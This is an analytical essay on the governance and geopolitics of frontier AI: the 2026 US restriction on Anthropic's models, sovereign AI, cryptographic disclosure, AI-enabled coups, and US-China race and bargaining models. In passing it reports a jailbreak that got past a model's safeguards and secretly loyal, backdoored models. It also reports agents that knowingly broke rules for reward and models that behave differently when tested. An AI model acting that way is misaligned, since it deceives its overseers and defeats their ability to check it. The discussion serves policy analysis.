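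For now, many of these countries can draw on both the United States and China, as Singapore and Kazakhstan do. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* predicts that this freedom will depend on how easily others can copy AI. Suppliers will compete for customers if copying is quick, but smaller states will come to depend on whoever controls chips and infrastructure if those are the bottleneck. A much longer American lead would make the Chinese alternative worth less, so a swing state that disliked Washington's conditions would have to accept them or go without.

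## What is wrong with a monopoly of access and how to prevent one

Even close allies of the United States can lose access to powerful AI. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to find and fix flaws in important software. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either version.

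### The restriction of June 2026

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave the order in a private letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreigner anywhere, including its own foreign employees. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

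The stated worry was a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had used to get round Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software flaws and shown how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that officials described their evidence only verbally and that the jailbreak was narrow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that weaker models, including the freely available Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat that comparison.

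Officials gave a different account. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he had refused. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said they did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* mentions a Semafor report that officials also feared a China-linked organisation had gained access to Mythos. If they did, they had a better reason to act quickly than the jailbreak, but still no obvious reason to cut off the British.

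Before the order, selected organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. The British government spent the following weekend asking for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The same article describes British hospitals and researchers losing tools they had built into their work, although Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days.

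The order also affected ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, though accounts differ on whether it already had access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the agency was about to get access, while The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists it among the users whom the order cut off. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, so it probably lost only the promise of access. Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reports a European Commission spokesman as saying that such measures should not discriminate against partners. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes the more damaging point that the order did nothing about American criminals and excluded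 French experts who defend power grids.

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again (Reuters, in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026), but reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, explaining that the Bureau of Industry and Security had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by them (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). It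 had also trained a new filter that stops the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but refuses harmless programming requests more often.

The ban probably did little direct damage. While it was still in force, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and open-weight models could do most of the work Europeans wanted from Fable 5, except for some cyberdefence, where being slightly behind an attacker can do real harm. Allied governments also learned how quickly Washington could cut them off.

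### The turn to sovereign AI

Sovereign AI is AI that a country can keep running without another government's permission. President Emmanuel Macron said that France would not buy models if somebody could "just flip the switch" overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). In a research note the same week, the German economist Clemens Fuest warned that the ban had exposed Europe's vulnerability. By his figures, the United States controls 75 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure, China 15 per cent, and Europe less than 5 per cent.

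Some of the plans are older than the ban, which gave them a new justification. Britain already had a £500 million fund for home-grown AI companies. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* explains that the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would grade cloud and AI services by how secure and independent they are, so that no supplier holds a "kill switch" over sensitive public work. On 30 July the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven very large AI data centres. It expects up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) compares this with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026 alone, which is about twenty times as much.

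Countries that want their own AI need chips as well as money. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, a project to build models for robots and factories. Noetra plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Japan will own its models but still depend on the US government for access to the hardware. Brookings therefore recommends partial independence, in which countries such as Japan, South Korea and the EU members would pool their strengths, stockpile chips and keep open-weight models in reserve, so that no single government could stop their most important services.

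The US government may not welcome even that. Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter to other governments. Under the draft, as Brookings describes it, they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. The immediate target is China's new AI organisation, but the wording would also cover a joint project by Japan and Germany. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

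### Who may know about broken codes

A second dispute in 2026 concerned knowledge that AI had produced. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results by Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither threatened systems in use, and Anthropic published both. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing was nearly ideal because the world is now choosing replacements for its older encryption and needs to know which candidates are weak.

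By December the findings were more serious and the companies were no longer publishing them all. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Any further work would go to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The Financial Times reported that unpublished discoveries had caused the alarm, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the effort to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

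In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings. They said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

There is a good case for temporarily keeping secret a way to break the encryption used by banks. If a company publishes it, criminals can use it within days, while the banks may need years to replace their software. But the NSA can also use a weakness that nobody else knows about, so outsiders cannot be sure whether it wants secrecy to give defenders time or to read foreign messages. Allied governments, like the public, cannot repair a flaw that nobody has told them about.

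Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure and against slowing the research. She wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The small gap between American and Chinese models supports her argument. If a Chinese laboratory could find the same weakness as an American one by next spring, pausing American research would mostly use up the time defenders have. The Chinese laboratory could take longer if the discovery needed an unreleased model well ahead of the public ones. Even then, restricting the details of an attack would protect people better than stopping research that could lead to a defence.

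### The objection from domination

Foreign users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why they might still have a complaint. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will, a power he calls domination. His main example is a slave whose kind master never beats him and lets him do as he likes. The master could change his mind tomorrow, so the slave has to keep him happy. Pettit thinks this slave is plainly not free, though he would be if freedom meant only the absence of interference.

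On this view, a country that needs American permission to use the best AI is worse off even in years when it gets that permission, because its ministers have to consider how a vote at the United Nations or a tax on American technology companies will affect the next licence. Britain may have been in this position in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute to test. The Financial Times reported that this was a first for a major model, and that British officials privately feared American companies were turning protectionist. The government did not criticise the company in public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a dependent government is cautious or content, and Britain may simply have had little to complain about,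 since OpenAI had given the institute its own new model a week earlier.

Critics of Pettit such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer answer that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a power that nobody will ever use takes no freedom away. This objection matters less to the argument about AI after June 2026, because the United States has used its power over access against its closest allies, over a fault that Anthropic says weaker models also have.

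A supplier might also object that declining to sell is not interference. This is reasonable when the buyer has no prior claim to the product and has not reorganised its work around it. The objection is weaker for medical uses, where patients do have a claim, and for a ministry that has already let its radiologists retire because it relies on the product.

Some restrictions are acceptable under Pettit's theory. A drug regulator can take a medicine off the market without dominating anyone, as long as the law limits its reasons for doing so and the people affected can challenge the decision. Lutnick's power over his list had no such limits. A statute passed by Congress would be better for Americans, who can vote the legislators out. Foreigners can't, so they would need another way to contest a decision.

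How badly a country is dominated also depends on its alternatives. If the leading models were two years ahead of the free ones instead of three months, the same letter from the commerce secretary could cripple a country's defences against hackers. The objection from domination therefore grows stronger as the policy of denial succeeds, unless those in the lead first accept binding limits on their power.

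### Capabilities too dangerous to spread

Defenders of restriction can accept all this and reply that some abilities should not be widely available, even if that leaves people dependent on the few who have them. Private citizens depend on a few official laboratories for research on smallpox, and hardly anyone considers that oppression. Amodei writes that AI may soon look less like cars and aircraft and more like nuclear material that someone could make into a weapon. He expects severe biological risks to be harder to manage than hacking, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the catastrophe could be larger.

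This reply is strongest for pathogens. Few hospitals need a model that can redesign a virus, and giving that ability to a thousand more institutions would add a thousand places it could leak from. Hacking is different because defenders need nearly the same ability as attackers. That is why more than 170 technology executives signed a letter in June asking the government to reverse the order, though some of them presumably also wanted access to the product.

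If an ability is dangerous, there is reason to check who uses it and what they ask for. The danger doesn't justify screening users by nationality, as the order did, or determine how many people should have the ability. A sole holder of a dangerous technology is itself a danger, and five vetted laboratories in three countries might be nearly as safe as one.

### How a monopoly could corrupt the democracy that holds it

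Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation. AI could replace the thousands of helpers whom someone normally needs to seize power in a democracy, much as it could replace a dictator's police. The paper describes three ways in which this could happen:

- Openly loyal systems. A head of government insists that military and administrative AI obey the leader's instructions, and removes the requirement that it also obey the law.
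- Secretly loyal systems. An insider trains a model that behaves normally in tests but serves the insider. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, the hidden loyalty can pass from one generation to the next and into every product built on them.
- Exclusive access. A small group has much better AI than everyone else for planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, and uses it before others know that it exists.

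A monopoly makes all three easier. Suppose the US government merged its leading laboratories into one secret project, and only 30 people knew what the newest system could do. Those 30 could run 100,000 copies of it, while Congress, the courts and the newspapers had only last year's public model. A president in a dispute with the courts might ask the system to find a legal pretext for ignoring them, draft the orders, predict which officials would resist and prepare material to discredit them. No staff lawyer would see the request, so none would resign over it. The secrecy that protected the system from Chinese spies would also hide it from the people who are supposed to supervise the president.

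Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the paper's argument is about what could happen and draws on no actual cases. A plotter would still need physical force, which for now means human soldiers. Seizing power would be easier for a leader already legitimately in office, who commands an army and can weaken the opposition gradually. In a country whose democracy score is falling, as V-Dem reports of the United States, this risk deserves more attention than a plot by programmers.

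A supplier's refusal is one of the few checks that currently exist on how a government uses AI, and the American government has already tried to remove it. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, and the two are in court. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that a national security directive of 5 June 2026 told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products. The government's position has some merit. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, told DW that Anthropic seems to claim the functions of a government for itself, and no voter chose its executives. But the government has offered no legal limit to replace the check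 it is trying to remove.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that independent experts audit models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most capable systems. Giving a legislature's investigators the same model as the president's staff adds little security risk, because both groups are already part of the state.

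### One Western project or several

Many people who fear a race with China favour merging the Western AI laboratories into a single project. Hadshar and Davidson considered this in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly the same as powerful AI. They were uncertain how a merger would affect security and the race, but tentatively opposed it because it would concentrate so much power.

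One security argument for a merger is that it would reduce the risk of theft. If four companies each have a 10 per cent chance of losing their model weights in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. A single project with equally good security would face a 10 per cent chance, and it could also have military guards. But spies who now divide their efforts among four companies would all target that project, and a government can require military-grade security from four companies without merging them.

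A merger would also lengthen the lead over China, because American companies now split their country's compute. In the earlier invented example, concentrating American compute as heavily as China's would extend the lead from about five months to a year. The merged project could use the extra months for safety work, and would have less reason to hurry without a domestic competitor. A merger would therefore be the best arrangement for denial, but it would also give one organisation the most power over everyone else.

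Several projects create more opportunities for a seizure of power, but also more people able to stop one. If each of four projects is as likely as a single project to contain someone who attempts a seizure, there will be about four times as many attempts. Four projects are safer only if each attempt is less than a quarter as likely to succeed as it would be with a single project. That seems plausible when the other three have models of similar strength and would notice an attack. This condition would fail if one project pulled far ahead, or if the same government controlled all four. Forethought's case for several projects therefore depends on the projects staying close in capability and legally separate.

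### What each remedy would fix

No remedy addresses all three kinds of monopoly (by a company, a state or a bloc) without seriously weakening security. The ratings below assume that American companies continue to lead.

| Remedy | Monopoly it addresses | Cost in security |
|---|---|---|
| Several developers | A company's, and to some extent a state's hold over its own citizens | More places from which to steal weights, and more pressure to hurry |
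| Rights of access for allies | A state's power over its allies | Slower response to a real threat, and more users to vet |
| Shared ownership | A company's hold on the profits | Small, if investors get no technical secrets |
| Legal limits on governments and companies | Abuse by a state or a company at home | Delay, and the loss of some military and police uses |
| Open weights | All three, but only for the released model | Permanent, because nobody can recall a dangerous model |

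Competition among developers protects customers from a company that raises its prices or refuses to serve them, but it did not protect Britain from the US government, because the Trump administration could act against one company after another. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a few vetted partners at the government's request. Having developers in more than one country would help, and this is the best argument for European or Japanese models, even if they are somewhat worse.

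Allies could instead negotiate a right to American models. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron led talks at the G7 summit in June about deploying the most advanced models through "trusted partners". A useful agreement would oblige Washington to give its reasons for restricting access, judge users by the risk they pose and let allies' testers examine the model. It could allow an emergency suspension of, say, ten days. Under those terms, Washington might still have issued the June order, but British and European experts would have seen the Amazon report within days and could have run the same tests on Kimi. If the threat were real, sharing the evidence would carry a risk, because every additional official who saw it could leak it.

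Such a right needs a means of enforcement. Pettit describes two protections against domination: rules that bind the stronger party, and enough power on the weaker side to deter abuse. That power would help allies enforce the rules. American AI depends on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory chips. AI Frontiers suggests that Europe also build the data centres that American companies are short of. Anthropic, for example, agreed in May 2026 to pay its rival xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. Brookings warns allies against using these strengths as threats, since Washington could retaliate by restricting chips. Rights won this way would also replace an American monopoly with one held by a rich bloc, because countries like Kenya have no lithography industry to bargain with.

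In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that private companies develop powerful AI under rules set by their host government, and that people, funds and governments around the world be allowed to buy shares in them. Foreigners would gain from the companies' success and have less reason to race against them. Ordinary company law already provides most of what is needed, so the plan could start sooner than a new international laboratory. The rest of the world would also fare better under this plan than under a secret national project.

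But shares are expensive. DW reported in June that investors valued Anthropic at almost $1 trillion. At that valuation, $10 billion would buy about 1 per cent, and many countries could not spare even $1 billion. Donors could buy shares on behalf of poor countries, which would meet some of their material claims. Those countries would then have a share of the income but still no control over access. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund had invested in Anthropic the year before, and Lutnick's order still shut out Qataris along with all other foreigners. Shared ownership can therefore spread a company's profits, but it does little to stop a state from cutting off access.

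Amodei's June essay, published shortly before the government acted against his company, proposes legal limits on that switch. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain level of compute for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only for one of those dangers, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Lutnick's order concerned hacking, so it might have been allowed on those grounds, but he issued it without a public test or an explanation. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre have since found Fable 5's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

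Anthropic would benefit from predictable rules, and a law it helped write might suit it better than its competitors, but that doesn't make private letters a better way to govern. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that major policies now reach individual companies by letter instead of as rules that apply to everyone. Kessler responded to calls for more rule-making by saying that more regulation does not mean more national security. He is right that testing and appeals take time, which could matter if a model were already helping someone attack a power grid, but a short-term emergency power would cover that case.

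Amodei also wants limits on companies, which he compares with the East India Company, a business that came to rule territory like a state. His example of a limit is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. A company can't expect outsiders to rely on a supervisor it designed itself, so mandatory testing and incident reports would be more effective limits. These limits and his proposals for civil liberties would make it less likely that the country on which others depend becomes a tyranny, but they wouldn't give foreign governments any say.

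Open weights are the only remedy that doesn't require anyone to keep a promise. Kimi kept working throughout June for everyone who had downloaded it, and a letter from Washington could not have stopped it. A bloc that controls the supply of chips could still limit how many copies a country can run. An ally with its own data centre and a recent open model could lose access to frontier models for a few weeks without closing a hospital. But its open model might miss flaws that an attacker with a model like Mythos would find, so the ally would still need a right to use frontier models for cyberdefence.

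## How an excluded rival may respond and whether promises to share are credible

Rights of access for allies would do nothing for China, the country the coalition most wants to exclude. Beijing could respond by racing to catch up, sabotaging American AI projects or going to war before the United States became too strong. It could also accept second place in exchange for a share of the benefits. Racing, sabotage or war could leave democracies less secure than they would have been without denial. To accept second place, Beijing would have to trust the United States to keep its promise to share after it had won, when nobody could force it to.

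### A race that both sides lose

In *The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one wins. He puts the race to AGI in the second category because he expects companies to learn how to build AGI before anyone learns how to control it. A system that escaped human control would be just as dangerous whether an American or a Chinese company had built it.

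Tegmark expects Amodei's entente to lead to a race in which both sides cut corners on safety, because he thinks a Western dash for superiority virtually guarantees a Chinese one. He is not reassured by most of the safety work companies do, because training a model not to say harmful things does not show what it would do if it had the chance. He challenges companies that claim to have a plan for controlling AGI to publish it, since even a company that lost the race would want the winner to keep control of its AGI.

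Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards for it, as countries do for medicines and aircraft. Nobody could release AGI without a numerical estimate of the risk, like the failure rates that regulators demand for jet engines. Tool AI could provide most of the medical benefits that people under authoritarian rule have a claim to, so this plan gives up less than it seems to. But Tegmark also expects the United States and China to strong-arm other countries into following their standards. The rest of the world would then depend on a monopoly shared by those two countries.

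Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause in training the largest models, so he was committed to this view before he wrote about the entente. His argument is weakest where it treats control as nearly hopeless for every developer. If a careful developer has a good chance of keeping control and a hurried one has a poor chance, it matters a great deal who is ahead and by how much.

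### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Amodei made that case in an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. If the United States and China are equally advanced, he said, it makes sense for both to keep pushing forward. If the United States is two years ahead, it might spend six months making its systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. No law binds both superpowers, although one law can slow all American companies at once. He admitted the plan might be futile.

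Amodei also explained why he wants export controls as well as speed. A country can lengthen its lead by accelerating or by holding its rival back, but accelerating uses up the time for caution that the lead was supposed to provide. This answers part of Tegmark's objection, because a coalition could deny China chips without speeding up its own AI development. But Amodei's original entente included "scaling quickly", and he told ChinaTalk that some acceleration would be necessary.

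Theory gives Aschenbrenner some support. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety for speed while developing a dangerous military technology. These states compete less when they learn that they are far apart in the race, and take more risks when they learn that they are close. Races in the model are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly raises the chance of victory, as he says it would with superintelligence.

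Events in 2025 and 2026 have weakened both views. The two-year lead has not appeared. If China's leading open-weight model is three months behind, as Raschka estimates, then using a quarter of the lead for safety, as in Amodei's example, would provide about three weeks.

A leader must also want to use its lead for safety. Anthropic did so in a small way when it held back Mythos Preview from general sale, but it did not delay the development of its next model. The US government is less likely to use a lead this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a "healthy lead" helps only if Washington cares about a safety regime, and finds that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended. The administration's June order to Anthropic was about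 hackers rather than loss of control over AI.

Tegmark's claim that control remains unsolved has held up well. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations from the summer of 2026 into OpenAI agents that knowingly broke rules to get a reward. They add that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently when they do. These findings show that developers can't yet rely on their safeguards, but not that a much more capable system would take over. Rendall and colleagues call that outcome uncertain.

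Amodei's prediction about China has fared worse. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people linked to the United States constructed almost all of the story of a race. The United States has not raced consistently either, since it has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. If Rendall and colleagues are right, Amodei was also wrong to tell ChinaTalk that the two countries would race as fast as they could by default. But public statements are poor evidence about secret programmes, and Chinese companies are plainly trying to catch up with American ones, whatever their government intends.

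### Sabotage

A rival that could not win an AI race might try to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state's bid for dominance through AI would provoke such attempts. They reason that if the leading state lost control of a superintelligence, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, its rivals would be at its mercy.

They expect a standoff that they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return. A state that wanted to stop a project could climb a ladder of increasingly drastic measures:

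1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn how far the project has got.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or the weights, so that the finished model disappoints. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment in a similar way.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles hit the data centre.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

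Data centres would be hard to defend. Nobody can currently protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments tell one another which actions would provoke which response, put data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only serves consumers.

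*Superintelligence Strategy* condemns an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, but it also says that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for might be large enough to be unacceptable. If so, successful export controls could provoke attacks on American data centres, even if the United States had never tried to dominate anyone.

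Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who later wrote with Rendall, argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the standoff could become dangerously unstable. If developers made their projects very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. Barnett and Scher add in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the standoff requires security strong enough to keep AI from terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage. They rate the risk of war under such a regime as high. Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development, so they have a reason to find fault with the alternatives. But the difficulty is real, because each security improvement that Aschenbrenner recommends against Chinese theft would also make covert sabotage harder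 and missiles more tempting.

### Preventive war

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, then China would regard an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was complete. China might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and gamble that the United States would not respond with nuclear ones.

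An American project could avoid the risk of a Chinese attack only if at least one of three things were true. China might not understand what superintelligence meant, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. China might not notice how far the project had got, but a project that needed so many chips and so much electricity would be very hard to hide. Or China might think it could win the race itself, in which case the two sides would be too close for either to pause for safety. Better protection against spies would not help, because China would keep pace if it could steal the research and have more reason to attack if it couldn't. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about AI races in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

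They conclude that both countries would be better off holding back if each could trust the other. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, each state would do best to race whatever the other did. Supporters of a democratic lead could say that a victory for democracy would be worth far more than 2. Katzke and Futerman give it a low value because the winner would still have to survive a war, keep control of the AI it built and stop whoever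 ran that AI from seizing power at home.

Rendall and colleagues share most of these worries but doubt that governments would start a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks would work, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power bombing another over a seemingly harmless computer project. History gives these doubts some support, since the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but let it build the bomb. Rendall and colleagues still think a government might risk nuclear war if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. They add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

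The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, questions the scenario's main assumption because he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. If so, China would have less reason to attack, but the United States would also have less reason to race. The argument in The Manhattan Trap is therefore strongest against Aschenbrenner, who is confident that a lead would be decisive, and weaker against Anthropic's view of a contest with no finish line.

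China could also respond in ways short of war with the United States. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) suggest that if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to their rule, they might merge their AI companies into one national champion, attack weak points in the chip supply or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. Brundage and Werner expect export controls only to delay when China gets very powerful AI, and they want Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not mean to undermine the Chinese government's authority. Such a reassurance would be worthless if democratic intelligence services tried to weaken autocracies from within, as Amodei wants. But to give it sincerely, Washington would have to abandon some of the people the coalition hopes to free.

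### Why Beijing might not believe a promise

War is costly, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explains why they sometimes fail. One reason is that each side hides its strength and exaggerates its resolve. Another is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break its promise. A declining state may reject a fair division and fight now because it expects its rival to grow stronger and demand a new division later.

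The coalition's offer has a severe form of this problem. China would first have to give up its chance of reaching powerful AI, and the United States would then have to share the benefits when China could no longer punish it for refusing. Even if an American president made the offer honestly, a successor could withdraw it. Lutnick's letter, which cut off even Britain, gave Beijing a fresh reason for doubt. The United States would face the same problem if it shared chips first, because China could accept them and then resume the race.

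### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much a rival must trust the leader's promise to share before it will stay out of the race. If the rival joins the race, it wins with probability *p* and receives *W*. With probability *c*, the race ends in a catastrophe and the rival receives *D*. Otherwise, the rival loses and receives *L*. If the rival stays out, the leader keeps its promise with probability *q* and the rival receives *B*. If the leader breaks its promise, the rival receives *L*.

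Staying out is worth *qB* + (1 − *q*)*L*. Racing is worth *pW* + *cD* + (1 − *p* − *c*)*L*. Staying out therefore pays when

*q* ≥ [*p*(*W* − *L*) − *c*(*L* − *D*)] ÷ (*B* − *L*).

Suppose that *W* is 100, *B* is 60, *L* is 0 and *D* is −100, with a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing is then worth 30 − 10 = 20 and staying out is worth 60*q*, so the rival will stay out only if it thinks the promise is at least one-third likely to hold. If the leader offers half as much, so that *B* is 30, the required probability rises to two-thirds. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

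The calculation so far assumes that a rival that stays out is safe from catastrophe. Tegmark would object that the leader could lose control of its AI even without competition. If the leader alone causes a catastrophe with probability *k*, and *L* is still 0, staying out is worth *kD* + (1 − *k*)*qB*. The table shows how this and other changes in assumptions affect the trust required.

| Assumptions | Lowest *q* at which staying out pays |
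|---|---|
| Original numbers, with *B* = 60 | 33% |
| Smaller offer, with *B* = 30 | 67% |
| *B* = 60, and a 5% chance that the leader alone causes a catastrophe | 44% |
| *B* = 60, and a 10% chance that the leader alone causes a catastrophe | 56% |
| *B* = 30, and a 10% chance that the leader alone causes a catastrophe | No promise is enough |
| *B* = 60, the leader causes no catastrophe, and the rival's chance of winning falls to 15% | 8% |

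A reckless leader therefore has to be more trustworthy about sharing, because staying out no longer protects the rival. If the danger from the leader is high enough, the rival may prefer to sabotage the leader's project, an option this calculation leaves out.

If Tegmark is right that races usually end in catastrophe, rivals should need little persuading not to race. With the original numbers, racing is worth less than losing if the chance of catastrophe is above 30 per cent. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use their own formal model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Self-interest would have this effect only if governments believed in the danger.

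In the last row of the table, chip controls that halve the rival's chance of winning reduce the trust it needs from 33 to 8 per cent, which favours denial. But the controls may also make the promise to share less believable, because a leader with little to fear from its rival does not have much reason to keep it.

The value of the offer also depends on who is judging it. A ruling party that fears losing power might value new cancer drugs less than an assurance that nobody would use AI to overthrow it. So the benefits that people have the strongest moral claim to may not persuade their government to stay out of a race.

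### When sharing knowledge prevents a race

Some bargains give the leader a lasting reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager looked for such bargains in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), using a mathematical model of two competing states. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which may produce a useful discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both. After an unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches transformative AI, which benefits it from then on and harms the other.

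Under one possible bargain, the state that is behind (the laggard) stops its research, and the leader gives it one older discovery each time the leader makes a new one. If either side cheats, the race resumes. The leader is guaranteed to finish first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying to develop it. Accidents become rarer because only one state is experimenting.

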